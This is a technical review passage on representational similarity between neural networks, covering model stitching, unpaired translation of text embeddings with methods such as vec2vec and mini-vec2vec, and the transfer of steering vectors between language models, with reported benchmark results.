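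These gains suggest that much of the mismatch between the encoders is a stretch or a shift. If so, the encoders share more linear structure than angular structure, which is a weaker match than the rotation that the idealised argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. But learned anchors and whitened products helped only in combination, so the evidence isn't clean. Learned anchors with cosines did about as well as random anchors with cosines, and random anchors with whitened products often did worse. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that some random anchors lie close to the average vector, so their products are small and easily swamped by noise.

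A successful decoder also doesn't imply close geometric agreement. For ViT-base and ViT-small, Svendsen and colleagues measured how highly an image's counterpart ranked among its nearest matches. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.28 for the anchors in the table above. The average squared difference between the two models' relative representations was 96 per cent of their variance. Yet decoders exchanged between the same two models scored 87 and 92 on the 20 broad classes, within about three points of each encoder's own decoder. The decoders only had to separate 20 classes, which can be done despite large geometric differences.

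### Training a connector

The other approach, model stitching, freezes the encoder of one model and the decoder of another and trains only a simple layer between them. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". They attached the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43 per cent on ImageNet, to the early layers of a similar network trained on ImageNet and to those of one trained on Places, a collection of scenes.

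| Convolutional layers taken from the other network | Error with ImageNet network | Error with Places network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 to 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 1 to 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 1 to 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first layers compute generic image features, while the later ones become specific to a task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a measure of similarity. If r is the borrowed encoder, D is the receiving model's decoder and s is the connector, then

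stitching penalty = (lowest error of D(s(r(x))) over all allowed s) − (error of the receiving model)

They restricted s to simple linear maps. For a convolutional network, s applies the same map at every position in the image. Networks that differed only in their random seed could be stitched at every layer with at most 3 percentage points of extra error. Stitching networks trained without labels into networks trained with them added at most 5 points. In one such comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, although stitching never added more than 3 points of error.

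One reason for the difference is that a connector can ignore features that the decoder doesn't need. For example, Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a connector can discard them. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another for a task. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, the first network became more accurate.

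Bansal and colleagues interpreted these results as supporting an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful models learn roughly the same internal representations. To check that the connector was not learning the task itself, they stitched an untrained encoder into a trained network and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. This control rules out a connector that can solve the task from any representation, but not one that can join two representations whose only common feature is that they separate the classes.

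A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the training procedure may have caused the failure. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small nonlinear connector to join DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, to SigLIP2, which also learned from text. They stitched the models at the second of 24 layers and tested the result on classifying satellite images. Accuracy was 25.1 per cent when they trained the connector directly on the labels. It was 51.7 per cent when they trained the same kind of connector first to reproduce SigLIP2's final features, and then on the labels. To measure how much the connector contributes by itself, they also inserted it between two halves of a single model. Stitches between the two models outperformed these controls, so the connector's extra capacity doesn't explain the whole result.

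### Stitching models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that a successful stitch doesn't show that two models capture similar information. They trained one classifier to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so that only shape predicted the label. They trained another to recognise background colour from images without digits. They then trained connectors on images in which each digit always appeared on its own background colour. The colour model's early layers, connected to the digit model's later layers, gave higher accuracy than the digit model alone.

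Since those images contained digits, some information about shape might have passed through the colour model. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the test on plain patches of colour, with a receiving model trained on greyscale digits. The stitched model matched each colour to its assigned digit with 100 per cent accuracy. They also replaced the first model with ten clusters of random vectors, one for each digit, and a connector joined these to the digit model just as successfully.

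The problem also occurs in larger networks. Smith and colleagues attached an ImageNet classifier's encoder to the last layer of a network that identifies ten bird species from recordings of their songs. After they assigned each of ten kinds of image to a species, the hybrid was right 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the birdsong network on its own recordings. Stitching at the first block gave only 15.4 per cent, so the method does not work for every pair of layers.

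Smith and colleagues attribute the successes mainly to clustering, and linear algebra shows why clustering could be enough. Suppose an encoder places the inputs of ten classes in tight clusters around the vectors m₁, …, m₁₀. If these centres are linearly independent, for any ten target vectors t₁, …, t₁₀ there is a matrix W with Wmᵢ = tᵢ for every i. The connector can therefore send each cluster to a place where the decoder gives the desired answer, regardless of the distances between the original clusters or the information that produced them. When Smith and colleagues made their random clusters noisier, and so harder to separate, the stitched model's accuracy fell.

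Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that, with an optimal decoder and an unrestricted connector, stitching causes no loss exactly when the replaced representation Z₂ contains no information about the correct answer Y that the borrowed representation Z₁ lacks, or I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0. If colour and digit always go together, either one determines the answer, so the stitch can succeed. Everything else that the two models represent may differ. The condition can hold in one direction and not the other, so they recommend testing stitches both ways. With a restricted connector, the conclusion holds only relative to what that connector can compute.

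Shared geometry does make stitching easier. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a family of similarity scores that includes CKA. High alignment can therefore guarantee a good stitch, but the converse does not hold.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* finds that training the connector to match the receiving model's internal vectors instead of the labels does not fix the problem. A model that relied on tiny coloured pixels could still look very similar at deep layers to one that relied on the pictures themselves. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which an optimiser starts from random noise and searches, for each training image, for a second input that the first model represents in almost the same way. The connector then trains on these substitutes, with the receiving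 model's own responses to them as its targets. If both models rely on the same cues, the receiving model should respond to a substitute much as it does to the original image; otherwise, its responses to the substitutes are a poor guide to ordinary images. Under this test, agreement between the pixel model and the picture model quickly fell to chance, while agreement between two ordinary networks trained from different seeds fell less sharply.

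### Does removing the connector solve the problem?

Relative representations avoid part of this objection, because no parameter of the decoder depends on the second encoder. No trained layer can move that encoder's clusters into place, so the decoder works only if the angles between embeddings already agree well enough across the two encoders. Success without a connector is therefore better evidence of shared geometry than success with one.

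However, matched anchors can provide some of the alignment that a connector would otherwise have to learn. In the random-cluster example, we could choose anchors from every cluster and match them with images of the corresponding digits. The random cluster centres are nearly perpendicular, so each vector has a large cosine with the anchors from its own cluster and a small cosine with the rest. A good digit classifier may produce a similar pattern. A decoder trained on the classifier's cosines could then label the random vectors correctly, even though they contain no information about the shapes of digits. Similarly, a colour model and a digit model could appear compatible on images where each digit has its own colour.

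The decoder can detect the difference only if its task depends on structure within the clusters. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain the same information about a detailed task, they also contain the same information about any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse does not hold. Reconstructing an image or telling apart 1,000 classes is therefore a more demanding test than sorting reviews into good and bad. So the drop from 78.9 to 48.3 between two vision transformers on ImageNet deserves as much attention as their success with 20 broad classes.

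Anchors are also paired data, because the second encoder has to process the same anchors as the first, or known counterparts such as translations. Somebody has to supply these matches. Moschella and colleagues used 300 anchors in several of their experiments. With the averaged anchors of Svendsen and colleagues, performance on images improved noticeably up to about 5,000 to 10,000 matched inputs, and little after that. Maiorca treats such matches as the common ingredient of methods for translating between models, because they determine which parts of the two spaces should correspond.

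The choice of pairs can therefore affect what a transfer appears to show. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself while shifting every label by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch still worked, especially at later layers, because the connector learned from the shifted labels to map each digit's representation to the output for the next digit. Mismatched anchors could similarly lead to wrong outputs from a decoder. A stronger test of shared geometry would be to find the matches from the two sets of vectors alone, which is the aim of methods that work without paired data.

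## How can embeddings be translated between models without paired data?

Unpaired translation means finding a map from one model's embedding space to another's, given a collection of embeddings from each model, usually of different texts. The method can use only the positions of the vectors in each collection relative to one another.

### When relations alone identify the match

Suppose a second model holds a rotated, unlabeled copy of the triangle of cat, dog and car from the first section, whose sides are 3, 4 and 5. The corners of the two triangles can be matched in six ways, but only one makes all the side lengths agree. The cat must be the corner where the sides of length 3 and 4 meet, and the lengths of those sides identify the other two corners. If both triangles were equilateral, however, all six matchings would fit perfectly, so we couldn't translate between the models even though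 all their distances match.

Unpaired translation needs relations that are shared between the models as well as distinctive. Suppose the second model has the stretched triangle, in which the cat is 6 from the dog and 4 from the car. The best fit pairs the longest side with the longest and the shortest with the shortest, which identifies the cat correctly but swaps the dog and the car. The squared differences between the paired sides add up to 9.9 for this wrong matching and 13.9 for the right one.

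When the two collections contain different texts, their vectors have no exact counterparts, so a method has to compare the overall shapes of the two clouds of vectors. This fails if the clouds are perfectly round, because they look the same after any rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of this for whitened clouds, which have been shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and equal, uncorrelated spread in every direction. Their means and covariances stay the same under every rotation, so they cannot reveal which rotation relates the two models. Without whitening, we could match the direction of greatest spread in one cloud with that in the other, then the second greatest, and so on, but each direction could still point either way. For vectors of 768 numbers, that leaves 2⁷⁶⁸ candidates. Finding the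 right one requires finer structure, such as clusters and lopsided regions.

### From words to whole texts

Researchers first tried translating word embeddings between languages. In 2013, as Dar (2025) recounts in *mini-vec2vec*, Mikolov and colleagues found that word embeddings from different languages had similar geometries, and used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between them. Later methods did not need the dictionary. Some trained the map against a second network, which was trained to distinguish mapped embeddings from real embeddings in the target language. Others matched words across the languages and then refined the matches.

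These methods could be fragile. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes failures typical of the adversarial methods, and credits another method with aligning even very dissimilar languages such as English and Finnish. Unsupervised alignment can also fail within one language, even when a linear map exists, according to *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which cites a 2018 study of English embeddings made by different algorithms. Another method from 2018, according to Dar, restarted its search 500 times to cope with noise.

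Words can also be matched using clues that longer texts lack. Most words have a counterpart in the other language, some appear in both languages, and frequent words tend to have frequent translations. Two collections of sentences, by contrast, may have no sentences in common.

### How vec2vec works

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed vec2vec, a method for translating embeddings of whole texts. They were partly concerned with security, because someone who obtained a database of embeddings without the texts or the model behind them might extract information by translating the vectors into the space of a model they can use. They also proposed a Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with the same objective on the same medium, but with different data and designs, converge to a universal latent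 space, and that we can learn to translate between their embeddings without any pairs. This is stronger than the original hypothesis because it requires a translation that we can find, but narrower because it does not cover models of different media.

Vec2vec trains several small networks together. An input adapter, A₁, maps the first model's embeddings into a shared latent space, and A₂ does the same for the second model. A common network, T, processes the latent vectors. Output adapters B₁ and B₂ then map the results into the embedding spaces of the first and second models. To translate a vector u from the first model to the second, vec2vec computes B₂(T(A₁(u))).

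Four losses guide the training:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks, called discriminators, that try to tell translated embeddings from the target model's real ones. Others try to tell which model a latent vector came from. The translator learns to fool them all.
- The reconstruction loss penalises any change in an embedding that goes into the latent space and back out to its own model's space.
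- The cycle-consistency loss does the same for an embedding that goes to the other model's space and back.
- The geometry-preserving loss compares the inner products between embeddings in a batch before and after translation, and penalises the differences.

One loss is not enough to find the right translation. Suppose we apply an arbitrary rotation to all the outputs of a perfect translator and undo it on the way back. Inner products stay the same and every round trip still ends where it began, so only the discriminators can detect that the cloud of translated embeddings no longer lines up with the target cloud. But the discriminators alone can't rule out a map that scrambles the texts while matching the cloud as a whole. Together, the losses favour maps that lay one cloud on the other without distorting it. If the cloud has no symmetries, there is only one such map.

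### Where vec2vec succeeds and fails

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Natural Questions, a dataset of user queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each of the two models embedded a separate set of a million passages. They tested each translator on batches of 8,192 new passages, translating the first model's embedding of each passage and finding the nearest of the second model's embeddings of the same batch. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translated embeddings whose nearest neighbour is the second model's embedding of the same passage.

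The experiments used five text-embedding models: GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite. GTE, E5 and Stella all build on the pretrained network BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly without translation, so the informative tests are between models with different backbones, where top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Leaving the vectors untranslated gave an accuracy of about zero. So did optimal transport, a family of algorithms for matching two sets of points, even though it had the easier task of pairing up embeddings of the same passages from both models.

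Accuracy fell when Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to other kinds of text.

| From | To | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTR | Stella | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| GTE | GTR | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| E5 | GTR | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The tweets were an easier test, with only 800 candidates instead of 8,192. On the medical records, even the translator from E5 to GTR did better than chance, ranking the right record at about 1,030 on average, compared with about 4,096 for guessing. The translators seem to have placed medical records in roughly the right region without distinguishing well between them. For GTE and E5, the untranslated vectors found the right record 98 per cent of the time and the translated ones only 54 per cent, so that translator lost similarity that already existed between the two models'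 vectors. Poor translation of medical records therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent them differently.

The other weak case was CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Top-1 accuracy was at most 0.35 for translation from text models into CLIP's space and at most 0.72 for translation out of it. For GTE and E5, accuracy was 0.01 or less in both directions.

Vec2vec was also unstable. In the translation from GTE to GTR, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.00 when Jha and colleagues removed the geometry-preserving loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators for latent vectors, or when they didn't tune the training settings. When they trained translators between two unrelated models from 15 random starting points, only 3 reached an accuracy of 0.8 within the allotted time. They chose the best of several starting points for their main results. Someone with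 only the two collections could not measure accuracy, so they might not know which run to trust.

The translated embeddings preserve some of the texts' content. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 company emails, then used an existing method to reconstruct text from them. A language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails for some pairs of models.

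### A linear map does as well

Dar suspected that a much simpler map would be enough, and that finding it did not require adversarial training. His method, mini-vec2vec, works as follows:

1. Subtract each model's average vector and scale all vectors to length 1.
2. Divide each collection into 20 clusters, and compute the cosine between every two cluster centres within each model.
3. Pair the first model's clusters with the second's so that the two tables of cosines agree as closely as possible.
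4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times, because a single clustering or pairing may be poor. Then treat the paired centres as anchors and describe every vector by its cosines with them, as in relative representations.
5. For each vector from the first model, find the 50 vectors from the second with the most similar descriptions. Use their average as a stand-in for the missing partner, and fit a rotation to these artificial pairs with the Procrustes method.
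6. Apply the map, replace each stand-in with the average of the translated vector's 50 nearest neighbours, and fit again. Repeat this up to 100 times, then make one last correction using 500 clusters.

Step 3 is the triangle puzzle with 20 corners. It seeks the pairing π that maximises the sum of Sᴬ(i, j) × Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)) over all i and j, where Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the two tables of cosines. This quadratic assignment problem has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings for 20 clusters, too many to check, so Dar used a program that improves a pairing by local changes and kept the best of 30 attempts.

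In step 6, each new map is the average of the old map and the newly fitted rotation. An average of two rotations is linear but usually not quite a rotation, so the final map only approximately preserves lengths and angles.

Dar used 60,000 passages from Natural Questions, set aside 8,192 for testing, and divided the rest between the two models without overlap. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 across all pairs of models. The last column below gives the average cosine between a translated vector and its correct target, after subtracting the averages.

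| From | To | Vec2vec, top-1 | Mini-vec2vec, top-1 | Mini-vec2vec, centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| GTE | GTR | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| GTR | E5 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| E5 | GTR | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Stella | GTR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| GTE | Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The method was much more stable than vec2vec. Only GTE and GTR caused problems, which Dar mostly fixed by using 30 clusters instead of 20. Even the failed runs were about 90 per cent accurate.

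*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) reran vec2vec and mini-vec2vec on ten pairs of models with texts from Natural Questions. It measured rank error (FOSCTTM), the average share of candidates that lie closer to a translated vector than its true match does. A perfect translation scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003 and vec2vec scored 0.41. The rerun therefore confirms that unpaired translation works, but not that vec2vec does it reliably. Vec2vec may have done poorly because Schnaus and colleagues averaged over runs, whereas Jha and colleagues selected the best run.

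### Finding the match without matching the position

The cosines show that mini-vec2vec can leave translated vectors well away from their targets even when its accuracy is near 1. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c are √(2 − 2c) apart. At a cosine of 0.5 this distance is 1, so the translated vector is as far from its target as the target is from the centre of the cloud. The share of the translated vector's squared length that lies along the target's direction is c², which is about a quarter at a cosine of 0.49 and half at 0.71.

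The nearest neighbour is still correct because the other candidates are even further away. The cosines between random vectors of 768 numbers typically differ from zero by only about 0.04, and by a rough calculation the largest of 8,191 such cosines would be about 0.14. Embeddings of real passages are more alike than random vectors, so the true margin is smaller, but a cosine of 0.5 can easily be the highest. In a collection of very similar texts, such as medical records, the same error could make the wrong text the nearest neighbour.

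Dar warns that centred cosines understate the agreement in the original spaces. The average vector accounts for roughly 30 to 70 per cent of every embedding's length, so removing it lowers the cosines. But leaving it in can make a useless translation look good. When Jha and colleagues used optimal transport to translate Granite embeddings into GTE's space, the average uncentred cosine with the right target was 0.85, although almost no passage was matched correctly. Vec2vec raised the cosine only to 0.87 but matched 95 per cent of passages correctly. The centred cosine is therefore a better guide to whether two models agree about individual texts.

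A centred cosine of 0.5 could mean that the two models' geometries differ, or that the method missed the best map between them. In Dar's experiments, runs that started from different initial maps ended with nearly identical cosines, which suggests that chance in the search explains little of the gap between 0.5 and 1. The method could still have a systematic error. The cosines from a rotation fitted on true pairs would show how much of the gap remains even with the best rotation.

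### What a successful translation adds to a similarity score

When unpaired translation succeeds, it shows that the relations the models share are also distinctive enough to identify the inputs. A high CKA alone does not show this. Two identical equilateral triangles have a CKA of 1 once their corners are matched, but we could not tell from their geometry which corner is which. Successful translation also gives us a map that we can test on new texts.

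The success of unpaired translation also avoids an objection to model stitching from the previous section. Smith and colleagues showed that a trained connector can join ten clusters of random vectors to a digit classifier, because the labels determine where each cluster should go. An unpaired method has no labels, and random cluster centres in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so the 3.6 million ways of matching clusters to digits would all fit about equally well. If two models arranged their texts in unrelated ways, an unpaired method would be extremely unlikely to reach an accuracy of 0.96 among 8,192 candidates.

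This is strong evidence that text-embedding models share some geometry, at least enough to tell ordinary passages apart. But the cosines show that the geometries are not identical. The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis also holds that the models converged. A successful translation cannot establish that by itself, because a common backbone or overlapping training data could also produce shared geometry.

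### Both collections must cover the same ground

These methods mainly assume that both collections of texts come from the same distribution, so that they cover the same topics in similar proportions. Suppose that 90 per cent of the first collection is about sport and 10 per cent about law, and the second has the reverse. A correct translation would put 90 per cent of the vectors where only 10 per cent of the second model's vectors lie, and a discriminator could easily detect the mismatch. Vec2vec's adversarial loss would therefore push the map towards translating sport vectors into law vectors. Mini-vec2vec has a similar weakness, because its clusters need counterparts in the other collection.

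The main experiments on text hardly test whether translation works when the two models have embedded different kinds of text. Jha et al. and Dar each took both collections from Natural Questions. vec2vec was also tested on tweets and medical records, but only after it had learned its map from two well-matched collections. Someone with a stolen database would have to train on embeddings of whatever texts it covered, and guess which of their own texts were similar.

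Schnaus and colleagues tested mismatched distributions more directly, though with images and text. Their method, GeoWarP, pairs up 30 clusters from each model, then alternates between matching individual vectors and refitting a rotation. Its average rank error was 0.154 when the images and captions came from separate parts of one dataset, COCO, and 0.236 when descriptions from another dataset replaced the captions. Most of the increase came from one way of computing the text embeddings. So the two distributions don't have to be identical. However, both datasets consisted of images or descriptions of images, and Schnaus and colleagues expect more difficulty with ordinary web text, much of which doesn't describe anything visible.

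The collections also need to be large enough. With a million GTR embeddings, vec2vec's accuracy was 0.01 when it had only 10,000 GTE embeddings and 0.81 when it had 50,000.

### Matching images with text

The original Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that unpaired translation should eventually work between images and text as well. Schnaus and colleagues tested this with seven vision models and three language models. On COCO, vec2vec was generally close to guessing, and mini-vec2vec had an average rank error of 0.223, compared with 0.154 for GeoWarP. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, had an error of 0.0006. GeoWarP's translations were still good enough to sort small photographs into ten classes with 47 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They captured the kind of scene in a picture but usually missed the details, which fits the coarse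 agreement that Koepke and colleagues found between vision and language models.

Similar methods work on some other kinds of data. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses mini-vec2vec to translate between the brain activity of different people looking at images, without using information about which recordings belong to the same image. On such recordings, GeoWarP had a rank error of 0.033. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA explained 69 per cent of the variation in how well translation worked. This supports the view that shared geometry makes translation possible.

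Balestriero and LeCun argue that the way a text encoder is trained matters more than its size. They trained a model with 109 million parameters to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same picture. When they aligned it with a vision model without paired data, the correct label was among the top five guesses for 64 per cent of images from 100 classes. Schnaus and colleagues had reported a best result of 56 per cent, using language models with up to 8 billion parameters. However, a captioning program that uses CLIP to process images generated most of the descriptions, so the text model's training data already contained information from a vision model.

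### Why unpaired translation fails

A poor translation may mean that the models don't share enough geometry, or that the search missed a good map. Yin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 21 pairs of vision and language models. They ran GeoWarP from five random starting points for each pair. Of the 105 runs, 68 failed, meaning that their rank error was above 0.05.

Yin and colleagues then pooled the models within each medium. This needs no image-text pairs, because all the vision models can process the same images and all the language models the same texts. They joined each image's vectors from the seven vision models into one long vector and reduced it to 768 numbers. They did the same for the texts with the three language models, then searched for a single rotation between the two pools. This rotation can be applied to individual models because each model's relation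 to its own pool is known. No case failed, and the average rank error fell from 0.146 to 0.010.

Pooling helped because the combined spaces were more alike (CKA of 0.73) than those of any single pair of models (0.48 to 0.68). One explanation is that each model's peculiarities partly cancel when several models are combined.

The pooled map also helps explain the earlier failures. GeoWarP searches for the map that scores highest on a measure of how well the two clouds fit together. In 44 of 48 failures that were still clearly better than guessing, the pooled map scored higher than the map GeoWarP had found, so the search had missed a better map. In 15 of 17 failures close to guessing, the wrong map fitted the clouds better than the more accurate pooled map, as with the stretched triangle, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

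Yin and colleagues also tried other kinds of data. The table's last column gives the rank error of a rotation fitted on true pairs, which indicates how well a rotation could do.

| Data | One pair of models at a time | Pooled models | Rotation fitted on true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images and captions | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.277 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| Radiology images and text | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
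| Molecules and text | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.056 |

Translation between English and Chinese, which are distant languages, worked poorly with single pairs of encoders. With pooled models, it worked almost as well as a rotation fitted on paired data, so the earlier errors did not come from a lack of shared geometry. For radiology and molecules, the paired rotations show some shared geometry, particularly for molecules, but the unpaired methods did little or no better than guessing. Their maps still scored higher than the paired rotations on the measure these methods optimise.

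Even when the rank error is small, many wrong captions can rank above the right one. For COCO, Yin and colleagues used 40,504 validation pairs, each an image with one caption, so an error of 0.010 means that about 400 captions are closer to an image than its own. On another dataset, the pooled method ranked a correct caption first for 22 per cent of images, and the rotation fitted on true pairs did so for 36 per cent. Dar's results between text models were far better, at 0.96 to 1.00, although the tests were not the same.

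For some pairs of models, no rotation translates the embeddings well. *DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) separately trained one encoder on optical satellite images and another on radar images of the same places. A rotation fitted on 8,000 true pairs placed the correct partner among the ten nearest of 4,000 candidates for only 7 to 11 per cent of images, compared with about 70 per cent when the encoders were trained together. An unrestricted linear map between the separate encoders did so for 28 to 32 per cent. This was a single training run, but it shows that two encoders can share structure well above chance without being close to rotations of each other. A method that searches only for rotations would do badly on such encoders, however good its search.

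Without pairs, it is also hard to know whether a translation has worked. CKA predicts success, but computing it requires matched inputs. Yin and colleagues instead checked whether a map paired the same images and texts as maps fitted separately for other pairs of models. On COCO, this separated good maps from bad ones much better than measuring how closely the two sets of embeddings fit together. But the cut-off chosen on COCO wrongly flagged 13 of 20 successful maps as failures on another collection, so the check may need some labelled examples to be reliable on new data.

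## Can a steering vector from one language model steer another?

Translating an embedding shows where a text would lie in another model's space, but not whether that model uses the position. Steering vectors test this directly. We add a vector from one model to the activations of another while the second model generates text, and the output often changes in the intended way. The strength of this evidence for shared geometry depends on which texts were used to fit the map between the models, and on how a random vector of the same length would have changed the output.

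### How to make a steering vector

Suppose we want a language model to write more cheerfully. We run cheerful and gloomy texts through it and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation on cheerful texts − mean activation on gloomy texts

Averaging removes most of what distinguishes one cheerful text from another, and subtracting removes what the cheerful and gloomy texts have in common. To steer the model, we add the vector to its activation h at the same layer,

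h′ = h + α v/|v|

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from cheerfulness. A small α has little effect and a very large one produces nonsense, so researchers usually tune it by hand, according to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*.

Researchers can also find a direction in other ways, for example by training a probe to recognise the concept and steering along the direction it reads from. The difference of means is the simplest method and often the most reliable. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared several methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in each of 32 languages, and the difference of means did best on average. Probe vectors scored 95.7 per cent for English but only 9.0 per cent for Greek.

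### How to move it to another model

A second model uses different coordinates and often a different number of dimensions, so we can't simply add the vector to its activations. Most methods take four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record the activations at a chosen layer of each.
2. Fit an affine map, x ↦ Mx + p, that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. M is a matrix and p is a fixed offset.
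3. Multiply the steering vector by M.
4. Add the result to the second model's activations and measure its behaviour.

Step 3 leaves out the offset because a steering vector is the difference between two points, and a shift that moves both points cancels. Suppose the first model's mean activations are (5, 2) for cheerful texts and (2, 1) for gloomy ones, so v = (3, 1), and the map makes a quarter turn and then adds 10 to the first coordinate. The map sends the two means to (8, 5) and (9, 2). Their difference is (−1, 3), which is also the result of applying the quarter turn alone to v. If we added the offset to the turned vector, we would get (9, 3), which is perpendicular to the correct answer.

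The strength of the evidence depends on the texts in step 1. If they are unrelated to the concept, the map carries the vector correctly only if the concept has the same linear relation to everything else in both models. If they include examples of the concept, the map can learn from them where the concept belongs, so its success is weaker evidence of convergence.

We also have to decide which layers to pair. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, paired layers at similar relative depths. Others pair the layers whose activations correlate most strongly. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns the pairing together with the map, and its results suggest that a poor pairing can make transfer fail.

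### Maps between token vectors

We can also fit a map without running any text through the models. At its last step, a language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the final activation with that token's unembedding vector. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the activation therefore raises that token's score. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a vector added at an earlier layer can still affect the final scores. A steering vector may work partly by raising the scores of certain words.

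Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used this idea to transfer steering vectors between models of the same family, which share a vocabulary of tokens. They used least squares to fit a linear map between the two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens, then applied the map to the steering vector. For example, they moved a vector for preferring immediate rewards from the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 to the 3-billion-parameter one. The tokens nearest to the transferred vector included "simpler" and "immediate".

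This method works best if the map is close to a rotation. Suppose two tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, so the steering vector (1, 1) raises both their scores by 1. If the second model's space is a rotation of the first, the rotated steering vector has the same effect there. If the second model's space also stretches the first axis, so that the tokens' vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the map turns the steering vector into (2, 1), which raises the first token's score by 4 but the second's by only 1.

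Lee and colleagues found similar angles between tokens in most of the models they compared within a family, though the Gemma2 models agreed less well. They tested steering in Llama3 and GPT-2, where agreement was mostly high. In Llama3, they varied the steering strength and measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that showed a given behaviour, such as sycophancy or hallucination. In GPT-2, they subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The transferred vectors usually had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors.

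Slightly earlier, *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) steered with a matrix instead of a vector, and used a linear map between word embeddings to transfer the matrix from GPT2-large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters.

### Maps fitted on ordinary text

Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text. In one example, without steering, the larger model continued a prompt with text about a new religion. When steered with a transferred vector for dogs, it continued the prompt with a story about a dog-catcher.

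Bello and colleagues' main quantitative evidence is harder to interpret. They gave Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly it preferred one answer, first with its own steering vector and then with the transferred one. On most tasks the two sets of preferences were highly correlated across questions. But the model prefers some answers much more strongly than others even without steering, so two vectors that had no effect would give a correlation of 1. They also added the map's offset to each steering vector, so all their transferred vectors contain the same extra component, whatever the concept.

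Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer test in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted maps in both directions between the same two sizes of Gemma on ordinary web text, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They then made steering vectors for 20 European languages from the difference between activations on each language and on English. They gave the models 163 English prompts that didn't ask for another language and counted how often the models answered in the intended one. Without steering, the models did so at most 1 per cent of the time.

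| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

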